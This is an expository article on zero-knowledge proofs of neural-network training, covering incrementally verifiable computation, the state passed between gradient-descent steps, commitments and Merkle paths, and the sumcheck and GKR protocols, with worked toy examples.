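# Incrementally verifiable computation and folding schemes for proving gradient-descent training

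## Why a training run needs one proof rather than thousands

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a machine-learning model resulted from a stated training procedure on a stated dataset. The *prover*, who trained the model, produces the proof, and a *verifier* can check it without seeing the data or the model and without repeating the training. Garg, Goel and colleagues formulated the notion in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* with two kinds of dispute in mind. In one, a lender is accused of using an unfair credit model, and in the other, a company has to show that it trained a model itself rather than stealing it.

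Neural networks usually learn by mini-batch gradient descent. The trainer divides the data into batches and, for each batch in turn, shifts the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch:

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{batch } i} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_{\theta_i}(x),\, y\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the parameters after $i$ updates, $f_{\theta_i}$ is the model with those parameters, $\ell$ is the loss (a measure of how far a prediction is from the correct answer $y$), $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. One update is a *training step*, or iteration. A run consists of thousands or millions of steps that all follow the same formula, and each starts from the parameters the previous step produced.

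Proving one step is already feasible for networks of moderate size. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves one update of an 8-layer network with 10 million parameters in less than a second. Proving a whole run is harder because of its length.

### What the proof asserts

The dataset and the model stay private, so the statement has to refer to them through commitments. A *commitment* is a short string that fixes a value without revealing it. Whoever made it can later open it to reveal that value, but not a different one.

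Let $c_D$ be a commitment to the dataset $D$ and $c_M$ a commitment to the final model $M$. In Garg and colleagues' formulation, the prover claims to hold a dataset that matches $c_D$ and a model that matches $c_M$, and claims that the training algorithm $L$ produces that model from that dataset. The verifier receives the two commitments, the proof, and the specification of $L$, which includes the architecture, batch size, learning rate and number of steps.

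Such a proof does not show whether the data were accurate, lawful or well chosen. A verifier who cares about such questions needs further proofs about the same commitments, for example that the dataset committed to in $c_D$ contains certain records, or that a particular answer came from the model committed to in $c_M$.

### Field arithmetic, circuits and witnesses

Proof systems work with equations over a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) always give another member of the set. The integers modulo a prime are the standard example. Modulo 13, 7 + 9 is 3, and one half is 7, because 2 × 7 = 14 leaves remainder 1. Practical systems use much larger fields, and Garg and colleagues' protocol requires a 128-bit field.

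Neural networks compute with fractions, which the trainer has to encode as field elements. In *fixed-point* arithmetic, an integer represents a fraction at a fixed scale. At a scale of 256, the integer 384 represents 1.5 and 64 represents 0.25. Their product is 24,576, which has a scale of 256 squared, so the trainer divides by 256 and drops any remainder to return to the original scale. The result is 96, which represents 0.375. This truncation has to follow every multiplication, and it is not a field operation. For example, dividing 5 by 2 modulo 13 gives 9, whereas truncation gives 2. The prover therefore supplies the quotient and remainder as extra values and proves that they are consistent with the product, which adds considerably to the prover's work.

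Graphics processors normally train in floating-point formats, which round differently from fixed-point ones. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), object that a fixed-point proof verifies a different computation from the one the hardware performed, and they propose proving the floating-point operations directly. With a fixed-point system, the trainer can avoid this mismatch only by running the fixed-point procedure and using the model it produces.

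An *arithmetic circuit* is a computation written as basic operations on field elements. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form of a claim about such a circuit. The circuit $C$ takes a public input $x$ and a private input $w$, the *witness*, and the prover claims to know a $w$ for which $C(x, w) = 0$. For a single training step, $x$ might hold commitments to the parameters before and after the update. The witness would then hold the parameters themselves, the batch, the gradients and all other intermediate values. The circuit outputs zero exactly when the update formula holds and the commitments match the parameters.

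### SNARKs and their guarantees

A *SNARK* (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof that the prover knows such a witness. Key generation takes the circuit and outputs a proving key and a verification key. The prover computes the proof from the proving key, $x$ and $w$. The verifier checks the proof using the verification key and $x$, usually with a small fraction of the computation the prover needs.

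A SNARK must be complete, meaning that an honest prover's proof always passes. It must also have *knowledge soundness*, meaning that an efficient algorithm called an extractor could recover a valid witness from any efficient prover whose proofs pass, except with negligible probability. A guarantee that a witness exists would be of little use here, because a commitment is much shorter than the dataset it fixes. Many datasets therefore match the same commitment, and some of them may well lead to whatever model the prover wants to claim. Nobody can find those other datasets in practice, so knowledge soundness ties the claim to the dataset the prover actually has.

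*Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Formally, a simulator that has never seen the witness can produce proofs that no efficient observer can distinguish from real ones. A zero-knowledge proof of training is abbreviated zkPoT.

Many proof systems are first designed as interactive protocols, in which the prover sends a message, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover has to answer it. The challenge is useful because the prover could not predict it when sending the first message. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* removes the interaction by having the prover compute each challenge as a hash of the statement and everything sent so far. The verifier later recomputes the same hashes. The result is a single file that anyone can check at any time. The security argument assumes the hash function is perfectly random, which no concrete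 hash function is, so applying the argument in practice is heuristic.

According to Garg and colleagues, generating a SNARK takes at least a thousand times as long as the training itself. Abbaszadeh (2026), in *Improving the Scalability and Applicability of Cryptographic Proof Systems*, attributes the narrow range of practical uses for such systems to high proving and verification overhead.

### One large circuit, or one proof per step

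The most direct way to use a SNARK is to treat the whole run as one computation. The trainer joins 10,000 copies of the step circuit end to end and proves them all at once. This is close to ideal for the verifier, who only has to check one short proof.

The prover's position is much worse. Garg and colleagues explain that most SNARKs require the prover to finish the computation, keep every intermediate value, and then load the entire trace into memory. If one training step leaves a trace of 1 GB, a run of 10,000 steps leaves 10 TB. Even for a linear model, one attempt they cite to prove training ran out of memory at 2,000 data points. The circuit also has a fixed length, so a trainer who generated keys for 10,000 steps needs a different circuit to stop at 9,000 or continue to 12,000.

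Some protocols ease the memory problem but add burdens elsewhere. Garg and colleagues built one for logistic regression that reads the trace from disk as needed, so memory sets no fundamental limit, but its proof grows with the number of records in the dataset. For 262,144 records (4 GB of data), they put the total proof size at under 350 MB, and the part of the proving that depends on both data and model took 518 seconds for a training run of about one second. Sun and colleagues' prover commits to the values on either side of each activation function, which splits the computation into pieces that don't have to be proved in the order of training. It then stacks similar operations from $N$ layers and steps and proves them together. Stacking adds only on the order of $\log N$ to the proof of a single operation, and the commitments grow with $\sqrt{N}$. But the circuit becomes wider by the same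 factor as it becomes shallower, so the amount of data in each stacked operation still grows with the number of steps.

The opposite design gives every step its own proof. The prover trains for one step, proves it and discards the trace, so it only needs enough memory for one step, and the run can stop at any point. But the total proof size and checking time grow with the number of steps. Suppose each proof is 20 kB and takes 50 milliseconds to check. A run of 10,000 steps then produces 200 MB of proofs, which take a little over eight minutes to check. The verifier also has to compare each pair of neighbouring proofs to confirm that step $i+1$ starts with the parameters that step $i$ produced. Without those 9,999 comparisons, a dishonest trainer could submit 10,000 correct steps from unrelated runs.

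For one auditor with a laptop, 200 MB of proofs is manageable, if inconvenient. The size becomes a serious problem when many parties have to check the same model, when the proofs have to go on a public ledger, or when the run is longer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention millions of steps for the largest models. On the same assumptions, one million steps would require 20 GB of proofs and nearly 14 hours of checking.

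### Incrementally verifiable computation

The solution came from Valiant's *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency* (2008), which followed a master's thesis from the previous year. Valiant imagined a computation that spans many generations. Each generation inherits the machine's current memory and might abandon the project unless it also inherits some assurance that the work so far is correct.

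Valiant asked for a machine that regularly outputs its current memory with a short proof that this memory is correct, while using little more time and space than the original computation. He called this *incrementally verifiable computation*, or IVC. Two simpler approaches use too much time or space. For a computation of $t$ steps on a machine with memory $k$, a complete record takes space $tk$, and each generation that takes over the computation has to reread all of it. A single short proof of everything so far is quick to check, but with the proof systems then available, the prover needed at least $t$ memory, and at least $t$ time between one proof and the next.

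Valiant's machine was deterministic and took no input along the way. Training consumes a fresh batch at every step, so it needs the more general definition that Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, in *Nova*, use, in which each step may take a private input. Let $z_i$ be the *state*, meaning the values, or commitments to them, that pass from one training step to the next. Let $w_i$ be the private input to the step, such as the batch. A fixed *step function* $F$ then describes the whole run:

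$$z_{i+1} = F(z_i, w_i)$$

The prover holds a proof $\Pi_i$ that $i$ applications of $F$ lead from the initial state $z_0$ to $z_i$. It uses $\Pi_i$, $z_i$ and the new input $w_i$ to compute $z_{i+1}$ and an updated proof $\Pi_{i+1}$. It can then delete the batch, the gradients and the old proof. The verifier receives only $i$, $z_0$, $z_i$ and $\Pi_i$.

Completeness now means that if $\Pi_i$ passes and the prover carries out the next step honestly, $\Pi_{i+1}$ passes too. Knowledge soundness means that whenever an efficient prover gets a proof accepted for $n$ steps from $z_0$ to $z_n$, an extractor can recover from that prover private inputs $w_0, \dots, w_{n-1}$ that lead from $z_0$ to $z_n$. The proof size and the verifier's work must not grow with the number of steps, but both may depend on $F$, so a larger model can mean a larger proof.

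It is not obvious that a single short proof can cover a whole training run, because a proof of step 10,000 must also show that the 9,999 earlier steps, which the verifier never sees, were correct. Valiant's idea was to merge two proofs into one by proving that the prover has both and that both pass verification. The merge needs knowledge soundness, which guarantees that the prover actually has the two proofs. Showing only that passing proofs exist would establish nothing, because short proofs of false statements also exist. Those are infeasible to find, so the only practical way to have a passing proof is to do the computation honestly. *Incrementally Verifiable Computation for NP from Standard Assumptions* (Datta, Jain and colleagues) sketches a version in which the prover merges proofs in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and keeps at most one per level. A run of 10,000 steps then leaves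 at most 14 proofs. This number still grows logarithmically with the length of the run, and later constructions reduce it to a single proof of constant size.

The number of steps need not be fixed in advance. Trainers often decide when to stop by watching the error on held-out data, and with IVC the proof after step 6,312 is a complete proof of the first 6,312 steps. If the trainer resumes the run the next day, they can extend the same proof. The verifier still learns the step count $i$, so a trainer who promised 10,000 steps cannot pass off 9,000. Kaizen, the system presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), produces a commitment to the current model and a proof of the entire run so far after every step. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) also produces a final proof whose size does not depend on the number of steps.

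For the run of 10,000 steps, the three designs compare as follows.

| Design | Prover's memory | Proofs to store | Verifier's work | Length fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circuit for the run | Trace of all 10,000 steps | One | One check | Yes |
| One proof per step | Trace of one step | 10,000 (200 MB) | 10,000 checks and 9,999 comparisons | No |
| IVC | Trace of one step, plus the work of linking | One | One check | No |

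The entry "plus the work of linking" leaves out most of the engineering. Before linking steps, a builder has to decide exactly what $F$ computes and what belongs in the state, then find an efficient way to prove a single step. The main tool for that is the sumcheck protocol. The steps can then be linked by checking each proof inside the next, or with less computation by folding, which merges two claims into one before anyone proves either. Folding can merge claims about whole training steps, as in Nova, or the smaller claims that remain after sumcheck. Kaizen and SUMMER show what resources complete systems need. The remaining topics are the prover's memory use, the delay proving adds to training, the soundness of a proof built up over thousands of steps, and whether a given run is worth proving.

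## Defining the training step and the state passed between steps

IVC applies one fixed function $F$ again and again, so the trainer first has to write the whole run as repetitions of a single step. A model with one weight is enough to show how. The model multiplies its input $x$ by the weight $w$. For an example with correct answer $t$, the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(wx-t)^2$, and its gradient is $(wx-t)x$. With one example per batch and a learning rate of $\eta = 1/8$, the update is

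$$w \leftarrow w - \tfrac18\,(wx-t)\,x$$

Suppose the starting weight is $w_0 = 1$ and the dataset has two examples $(x,t)$, first $(2,6)$ and then $(1,4)$. In this example, $w_i$ is the weight after $i$ steps, not a private input. In the first step the model predicts 2 instead of 6, so the error is −4, the gradient is −8, and the weight rises by 1 to $w_1 = 2$. In the second step it predicts 2 instead of 4, so the error and the gradient are both −2, and the weight rises by 0.25 to $w_2 = 2.25$. At a fixed-point scale of 256, the three weights are the integers 256, 512 and 576, and truncation never discards a remainder.

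The simplest $F$ has $w$ as its state and the example as its private input. Farooqi, Ghazi and Anwar, in *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Simple Models*, built a circuit close to this one for a model with a weight and a bias. The circuit is small, with just over 60 *constraints* (equations with one multiplication each, a common measure of circuit size) for a batch of 32 examples, and the proof takes under 0.3 seconds. But nothing ties the examples to a particular dataset. A prover who has reached $w_1 = 2$ and wants a weight of 10 can supply the example $(1, 66)$, and the proof passes because the update is correct for that example.

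### What belongs in the state

A value belongs in the state if a later step depends on it and the prover must not be free to choose it again. For a realistic run, that gives a state with six fields:

$$z_i = (C_i,\; O_i,\; i,\; c_D,\; c_s,\; c_0)$$

$C_i$ is a commitment to the current parameters, $O_i$ is a commitment to the optimizer's memory, and $i$ is the step counter. The other three fields are commitments to the dataset ($c_D$), the random seed ($c_s$) and the initial model ($c_0$). $F$ updates the first three fields and copies the last three unchanged. A builder could instead write $c_D$ into $F$ as a constant, but then every new dataset would need a new circuit and new keys. The architecture, batch size and learning-rate formula can be constants because they are part of the public specification of the training algorithm.

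The optimizer's memory is easy to overlook because plain gradient descent has none, but most practical optimizers keep some. *Momentum* keeps a running sum $m$ of past gradients and moves the parameters along $m$ instead of the latest gradient. Suppose the toy run halves $m$ at each step before adding the new gradient. After the first step, $m$ is −8. In the second step it becomes −4 − 2 = −6, and the weight rises to 2.75. If $m$ is a private input rather than part of the state, the prover can claim that it was −124 after the first step. The second step then gives $m = -62 - 2 = -64$ and a weight of 10, even with genuine data and a correctly computed gradient. By choosing $m$ freely, the prover can reach any model in one step.

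Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address the same problem in a system that replays randomly chosen steps instead of proving all of them. They write a step as a function from parameters, optimizer state and batch to new parameters and new optimizer state, and the trainer records a separate fingerprint of each. According to their soundness proof, a trainer can slip in an invalid update only by swapping the optimizer state, the fingerprint of the parameters, or both.

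AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages per parameter, so for a network with 10 million parameters the commitments $C_i$ and $O_i$ together cover 30 million values. Some runs need further fields in the state. Batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network, keeps running averages that the finished model uses. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that also commits to counters of how much data each source has supplied in the current pass, so that the proof can enforce quotas.

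The parameters themselves stay in the witness, along with the batch and intermediate values such as the gradients and the activations (the outputs of the network's layers). The witness also includes a *membership path* for each record in the batch, which shows that the record is in the dataset. The trainer commits to the dataset with a Merkle tree, which hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The path contains the neighbouring hash at each level, which the circuit uses to recompute the root from the record. The left and right turns along the path also fix the record's position.

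One application of $F$ then does the following:

1. It computes the learning rate from $i$, and the positions of the batch's records from $i$ and the seed.
2. It checks each record's path against $c_D$ at the required position.
3. It computes the gradients and the update from the parameters in $C_i$ and the optimizer memory in $O_i$.
4. It outputs $C_{i+1}$, $O_{i+1}$ and $i+1$, with $c_D$, $c_s$ and $c_0$ unchanged.

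### The base case

Every step except the first relies on a proof of the steps before it. Kothapalli and colleagues handle the first step with a separate branch in the circuit. When the step count is 0, the circuit applies $F$ to $z_0$ without using an earlier proof and outputs a hash of several values, including the count 1, $z_0$ and the new state. In every later step, the circuit checks the incoming hash against the count, $z_0$ and the current state, then outputs a new hash with the same $z_0$ and the count increased by one. A prover can enter the first-step branch at any time, but doing so resets the count to 1, so the prover cannot use it to substitute a different model in the middle of a long run.

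Two of the six fields, the counter and $c_0$, overlap with the count and $z_0$ that Nova already carries. The state still needs the counter because Nova passes $F$ only the state and the private input, and $F$ uses the counter to work out the learning rate and the batch. The field $c_0$ is redundant in Nova, where the verifier sees $z_0$, but it matters in a scheme that does not carry $z_0$ forward.

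The verifier still has to check that, in $z_0$, the counter is 0, $C_0$ equals $c_0$, the dataset and seed commitments are the published ones, and $O_0$ commits to the optimizer's prescribed initial state, usually zeros. Liu and Sharma give their verifier the complete initial parameters and optimizer state. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the verifier may have only commitments. For instance, Sun and colleagues have the trainer commit to the data, labels and initial weights together.

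A commitment to the initial model fixes that model but does not show where it came from. The company that has to prove it did not steal its model could commit to a stolen model as $c_0$, train for a few steps at a low learning rate and produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the base case must also prove that the declared initialization method produces the initial parameters from a random seed. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes existing proofs of training as starting from the training data and a random seed. For fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model, the verifier can check that $c_0$ is a commitment to the published model.

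### What a missing field permits

In the toy run, an honest prover gets 2.25. In each of the following deviations, the prover applies the update formula correctly to the values it supplies, so a verifier that checks only the arithmetic would accept the result.

| Deviation | Final weight | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace $(1,4)$ with $(1,8)$ after the first step | 2.75 | Dataset commitment, copied unchanged |
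| Use $(2,6)$ twice | 2.5 | Batch positions computed from seed and counter |
| Use the two examples in reverse order | 2.1875 | Batch positions computed from seed and counter |
| Start from $w_0 = 3$ | 3.125 | Commitment to the initial model |
| Leave out the second step | 2 | Step counter |
| Use $\eta = 1/4$ in the second step | 2.5 | Learning rate computed from the counter |

The counter is of little use unless the proof also enforces the learning-rate rule. If the prover can supply $\eta$ privately, they can set it to zero, so that the step raises the counter without changing the model. A proof of 10,000 steps might then cover only 6,000 steps of training and 4,000 that left the model unchanged. Including the schedule in $F$ as a formula in $i$ prevents this. If the schedule is secret, the state needs to include a commitment to it.

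Membership paths show only that each record is somewhere in the dataset, so $F$ must also check how batches are selected. Otherwise, a prover could leave out the records that make the model behave as the regulator wants. The simplest remedy is a fixed order, in which step $i$ uses the next $B$ records in the tree, but the trainer still decides that order when building the tree. With a random order, $F$ computes the positions from the seed. Akgül and colleagues' design offers both a public sampler, which anyone can replay, and a private one, which hides which records each step used.

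If the trainer alone picks the seed that determines the random order, they can run the training under a thousand seeds, keep the model they like best and prove only that run. Cryptographers call this *grinding*. Committing to the seed does not prevent it if the trainer commits after trying the seeds.

### The recursive state in VeriDP

The state in *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) contains most of these fields. The system proves that training followed a particular privacy mechanism, but the way it links steps does not depend on that mechanism. Between steps, it carries the Merkle root of the dataset, a commitment to the initial model, the iteration index, a batch index and the current weights, along with the proof so far. The batch, the membership paths, the per-example gradients and the secret part of the seed stay in the witness. The state has no field for optimizer memory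 because the update is plain gradient descent with added noise. The learning rate is a public constant.

The base proof shows that the prover knows an initial model that matches the commitment and meets any declared constraints, such as its dimensions and the range of its parameters. As described, this would not exclude a stolen starting model. Each later proof must show that the new weights follow from the previous ones and that every record in the batch has a valid path to the same root. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also require the paths to match the batch index, but the eight steps of their protocol include no rule for converting that index into positions in the tree. A builder who wants to prevent the prover from choosing the batches would have to add such a rule.

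For the seed, the trainer picks a random value $k$ and publishes a commitment $c_k$ to it. The seed for step $i$ is then

$$s_i = k \oplus H(c_k,\ \text{run identifier},\ i,\ \text{batch index},\ c_D)$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\oplus$ combines two bit strings by exclusive-or. VeriDP uses the seed to generate noise, but the same construction could select batches. Because the hash includes the step and the dataset, the trainer cannot reuse a favourable seed at another step or with other data.

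Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that this also prevents grinding, partly because each candidate seed would require a complete new proof. That seems too strong, because a trainer can compute the seeds for many values of $k$, train under each without proving anything, and publish $c_k$ only for the best one. Ordinary training takes very little compute compared with proving. They also recommend further precautions for deployment: logging the commitment publicly before training, adding public randomness such as a blockchain block hash, and allowing only one proof per run identifier. Of these, the public randomness is the essential one, and it must be generated after the trainer logs $c_k$. Otherwise the trainer can finish the search before logging anything.

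VeriDP also differs from the six-field state by passing on the weights themselves rather than a commitment to them. The protocol lists the weights among the public inputs, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's aim of hiding the model's parameters. Passing on the weights also makes the state very large, since the biggest network in the paper's tests has 11.2 million of them.

### The cost of carrying the parameters

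A large state adds many constraints to the linking circuit, which has to hash it. In Nova, the circuit hashes the incoming state to check it and the outgoing state to pass it on. For a short state, this hashing is a small part of the overhead. Kothapalli and colleagues count about 20,600 constraints of recursion overhead per step, of which 2,300 are for hashing.

With 10 million parameters in the state, hashing is by far the largest part of the overhead. Poseidon, a hash function designed for arithmetic circuits, needs roughly 390 constraints to hash eight field elements. Hashing 10 million elements once therefore takes about 480 million constraints, more than 20,000 times Nova's entire recursion overhead. Packing ten 24-bit parameters into each element of a 252-bit field reduces the total to about 48 million constraints, still over 2,000 times Nova's recursion overhead. Better hash functions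 help less. *On Efficient and Secure Compression Modes for Arithmetization-Oriented Hashing* reports proof generation up to 2.5 times as fast as with Poseidon in binary Merkle trees.

Hashing the batch takes far fewer constraints because the batch is small. For 16 images of 784 pixels from a dataset of 60,000, hashing the images and checking their membership paths with Poseidon takes under 700,000 constraints, even without packing. Merkle paths are therefore a reasonable choice for the data, but they suit the parameters poorly because every parameter changes at every step.

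When proving inference, the prover must show both that a committed model gave a certain answer and that the parameters in the proof match the commitment. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) reports that with existing methods this second check can take more than 90% of the prover's time for some larger models. The parameters stay the same from one inference proof to the next, whereas a training step involves two sets, one before the update and one after.

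### Carrying a commitment instead

The alternative is to keep only $C_i$ in the state and never recompute it inside the circuit. The prover computes each commitment outside the circuit with ordinary code, which takes far less computation. The proof system then has to show that the parameters in the witness are the ones in the commitment. A SNARK that can do this is called a *commit-and-prove* SNARK. Lycklama and colleagues' version reduces the overhead of the commitment check for VGG, an image-recognition network, from 11.5 times to 1.1 times.

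For training, the proof of step $i$ shows that $C_i$ opens to the old parameters, that $C_{i+1}$ opens to the new ones, and that the update formula connects the two. The proof of step $i+1$ takes $C_{i+1}$ from the state and shows that it opens to the parameters that step starts from. Since nobody can feasibly open a commitment to two different values, step $i+1$ must start from the parameters that step $i$ produced. In the toy run, the proof of the first step shows that $C_1$ opens to 2. A prover starting the second step from 3 would have to open $C_1$ to 3 as well.

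Opening a commitment in full would mean reading out all 10 million parameters, which is the work the commitment was meant to avoid. The prover therefore uses a polynomial commitment, which treats the parameters as values of a polynomial and lets the prover prove the polynomial's value at a single random point. The state stays a few hundred bytes long whatever the size of the model. The prover still has to compute a new commitment to all the parameters at every step. Each step also produces new claims about the values, at random points, of the polynomials committed to in $C_i$ and $C_{i+1}$, and the linking method has to check or merge these claims.

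## Proving a single training step with the sumcheck protocol

Nearly all the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication, and a circuit with one gate for every multiplication would be enormous. The *sumcheck protocol* avoids such a circuit by reducing a claim about a large sum, such as the sums that make up a matrix product, to a claim about one value. It also reduces how much data the prover must commit to. In *Sum-check Is All You Need*, Thaler (2025) divides a SNARK prover's work into committing to data and proving that the committed data is well-formed, and argues that the fastest SNARKs use sumcheck to keep both small.

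### Turning a table into a polynomial

Sumcheck works on polynomials, so the prover first turns each table of numbers, such as a weight matrix, into a polynomial. Take a table $f$ with $2^v$ entries and label each entry with a string of $v$ bits. A polynomial is *multilinear* if no variable in it has a power above one. Exactly one multilinear polynomial in $v$ variables equals the table's entry at every bit string. This polynomial is the table's *multilinear extension*, $\tilde f$:

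$$\tilde f(x_1,\dots,x_v) = \sum_{b\in\{0,1\}^v} f(b)\prod_{j=1}^{v}\big(b_jx_j + (1-b_j)(1-x_j)\big)$$

The product is 1 when $x$ equals $b$ and 0 when $x$ is any other bit string, so only the matching entry remains. The variables can also take any other value in the field, and at a random point the result depends on every entry. Two tables that differ in even one entry have different extensions, which agree at a random point with probability at most $v/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the size of the field. Checking the extension's value at one random point can therefore replace checking every entry of the table.

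Consider four weights $w$ and four inputs $a$, with arithmetic modulo 101:

| Label $(x_1,x_2)$ | Weight $w$ | Input $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0,1) | 3 | 3 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 5 | 2 |

The extensions are $\tilde w = 1 + x_1 + 2x_2 + x_1x_2$ and $\tilde a = 2 - x_1 + x_2$. At (1,1), for example, they give 5 and 2, as in the table.

### Sumcheck round by round

Suppose the prover claims that the dot product of the weights and inputs is 23. Equivalently, the polynomial $g = \tilde w\,\tilde a$ sums to 23 over the four two-bit strings. The verifier could add up the terms directly, but with $v$ variables there are $2^v$ of them. Sumcheck instead takes $v$ rounds, and each round replaces one variable with a random number.

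In the first round, the prover keeps $x_1$ as a variable $T$, adds up over $x_2$, and sends the resulting polynomial:

$$s_1(T) = g(T,0) + g(T,1) = (1+T)(2-T) + (3+2T)(3-T) = 11 + 4T - 3T^2$$

The verifier checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = 11 + 12 = 23$, then picks a random number, say $r_1 = 2$, and computes $s_1(2) = 7$. The prover now has to show that $g(2,0) + g(2,1) = 7$.

In the second round, the prover sends

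$$s_2(T) = g(2,T) = (3+4T)\,T = 3T + 4T^2$$

The verifier checks that $s_2(0) + s_2(1) = 0 + 7 = 7$, picks $r_2 = 3$, and computes $s_2(3) = 45$. The remaining claim is that $g(2,3) = 45$. Since $\tilde w(2,3) = 15$ and $\tilde a(2,3) = 3$, the claim is true and the verifier accepts.

With more variables, the prover's message in round $j$ is

$$s_j(T) = \sum_{b_{j+1},\dots,b_v\in\{0,1\}} g(r_1,\dots,r_{j-1},T,b_{j+1},\dots,b_v)$$

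The verifier checks that $s_j(0)+s_j(1)$ equals $s_{j-1}(r_{j-1})$ and that the degree of $s_j$ is no higher than it should be.

A prover who claims 24 instead of 23 cannot send the true $s_1$, because it fails the first check. They could send $11 + 5T - 3T^2$, which passes with 11 + 13 = 24. But at $r_1 = 2$ this polynomial gives 9 instead of 7, so the prover starts the second round with another false claim. They escape only if the verifier happens to pick a point where the false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree on at most $d$ points, so over $v$ rounds the probability that a false claim passes, called the *soundness error*, is at most

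$$\frac{vd}{|\mathbb{F}|}$$

In the example, $v = d = 2$ and the bound is 4/101, or about 4%. In a 128-bit field, a polynomial with 30 variables and degree 3 in each gives a bound below $10^{-36}$. Yaluhin warns in *Understanding GKR* that the 31-bit field used in some fast proof systems is too small, especially once the Fiat–Shamir transform removes the interaction. Developers who use this field draw the random challenges from a larger one with about $2^{124}$ elements, where arithmetic is slower.

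After the first round, the prover multiplies the first half of each table by $1 - r_1$ and the second half by $r_1$, then adds corresponding entries. With $r_1 = 2$, the four weights become 3 and 7, and the four inputs become 0 and 1. The tables halve again after every round, so the total work of computing all the messages is proportional to the size of the original tables.

As described so far, sumcheck is not zero knowledge. For instance, $s_1(0) = 11$ reveals the dot product of the first two weights and inputs. To hide such values, the prover commits to a random polynomial $\gamma$ with the same variables and degrees as $g$ and states its sum $\Gamma$. The verifier picks a random $\rho$, and they run sumcheck on $g + \rho\gamma$, whose sum should be the original sum plus $\rho\Gamma$.

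### Why a matrix product is cheap to prove

Let $X$ and $Y$ be $n \times n$ matrices with product $Z$, where $n$ is a power of two. The label of an entry is its row number followed by its column number, both in binary. The usual rule for matrix multiplication then becomes an equation between polynomials:

$$\tilde Z(p,q) = \sum_{b\in\{0,1\}^{\log_2 n}} \tilde X(p,b)\,\tilde Y(b,q)$$

When $p$ and $q$ are bit strings, this is the ordinary formula for one entry of $Z$. Both sides are multilinear in $p$ and $q$, and only one multilinear polynomial can match a given table, so the two sides are equal at every point.

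The verifier picks a random row point $r$ and column point $s$, and the prover states the value of $\tilde Z(r,s)$. They run sumcheck on the right-hand side, which has $\log_2 n$ variables and degree 2 in each. After $\log_2 n$ rounds, a random point $t$ has replaced the variables $b$, leaving one claim about $\tilde X(r,t)$ and one about $\tilde Y(t,s)$. If the prover committed to $Z$ beforehand and even one entry is wrong, the equation still holds at $(r,s)$ with probability at most $2\log_2 n/|\mathbb{F}|$.

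Once $r$ is fixed, the values $\tilde X(r,b)$ form a vector of $n$ numbers, which is a weighted sum of the rows of $X$. The prover computes it in one pass over the $n^2$ entries of $X$, and a similar pass over $Y$ gives a weighted sum of its columns. Sumcheck then runs on these two vectors of length $n$, as in the earlier example with vectors of length four, and adds work of order $n$. The prover therefore does work of order $n^2$ beyond the multiplication itself, and can do the multiplication by any method.

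A gate-by-gate circuit has $n^3$ multiplication gates, one for each product of an entry of $X$ with an entry of $Y$ in the matrix multiplication. For $n = 512$, that is about 134 million gates, whereas each matrix has only 262,144 entries. With sumcheck, the prover sends three field elements in each of nine rounds.

The saving is smaller for the long, thin matrices that small batches produce. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and a batch of 16 examples, the product takes about 4.2 million multiplications and the three matrices have 278,528 entries in total. That is about 15 multiplications per entry, compared with 171 for the square matrices. A larger batch raises the ratio because the prover still passes over the weights only once.

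Sun and colleagues stack products of the same shape by giving each one a random weight and running one sumcheck on the weighted sum. This leaves a single claim about each stack of matrices instead of separate claims about every matrix. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, prove a network of $M$ operations on $n \times n$ matrices with work of order $Mn^2$, and compress the result into a proof whose size grows only with $\log(Mn)$. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, avoid the $n^3$ gates another way. They verify matrix products by proximity testing, which checks whether data is close to a valid codeword of an error-correcting code. In one benchmark, this reduced the number of constraints by a factor of 30 and the proving time by a factor of 8.

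### Chaining claims with GKR

The matrices in a product usually come from an earlier operation. The prover could commit to all of them, but the GKR protocol (named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum) makes most of those commitments unnecessary by applying sumcheck to a circuit layer by layer, from outputs back to inputs.

Number the layers from 0 (the outputs) to $d$ (the inputs), and let $\tilde V_i$ be the multilinear extension of the values in layer $i$. Each layer depends on the next one as follows:

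$$\tilde V_i(x)=\sum_{y,z}\Big[\mathrm{add}_i(x,y,z)\big(\tilde V_{i+1}(y)+\tilde V_{i+1}(z)\big)+\mathrm{mul}_i(x,y,z)\,\tilde V_{i+1}(y)\,\tilde V_{i+1}(z)\Big]$$

The sum runs over all pairs of labels in layer $i+1$. When $x$, $y$ and $z$ are bit strings, $\mathrm{add}_i(x,y,z)$ is 1 if gate $x$ adds the values with labels $y$ and $z$, and 0 otherwise. The function $\mathrm{mul}_i$ does the same for multiplication gates. Both functions depend only on the circuit's public wiring, so the verifier can evaluate them without the prover's private values.

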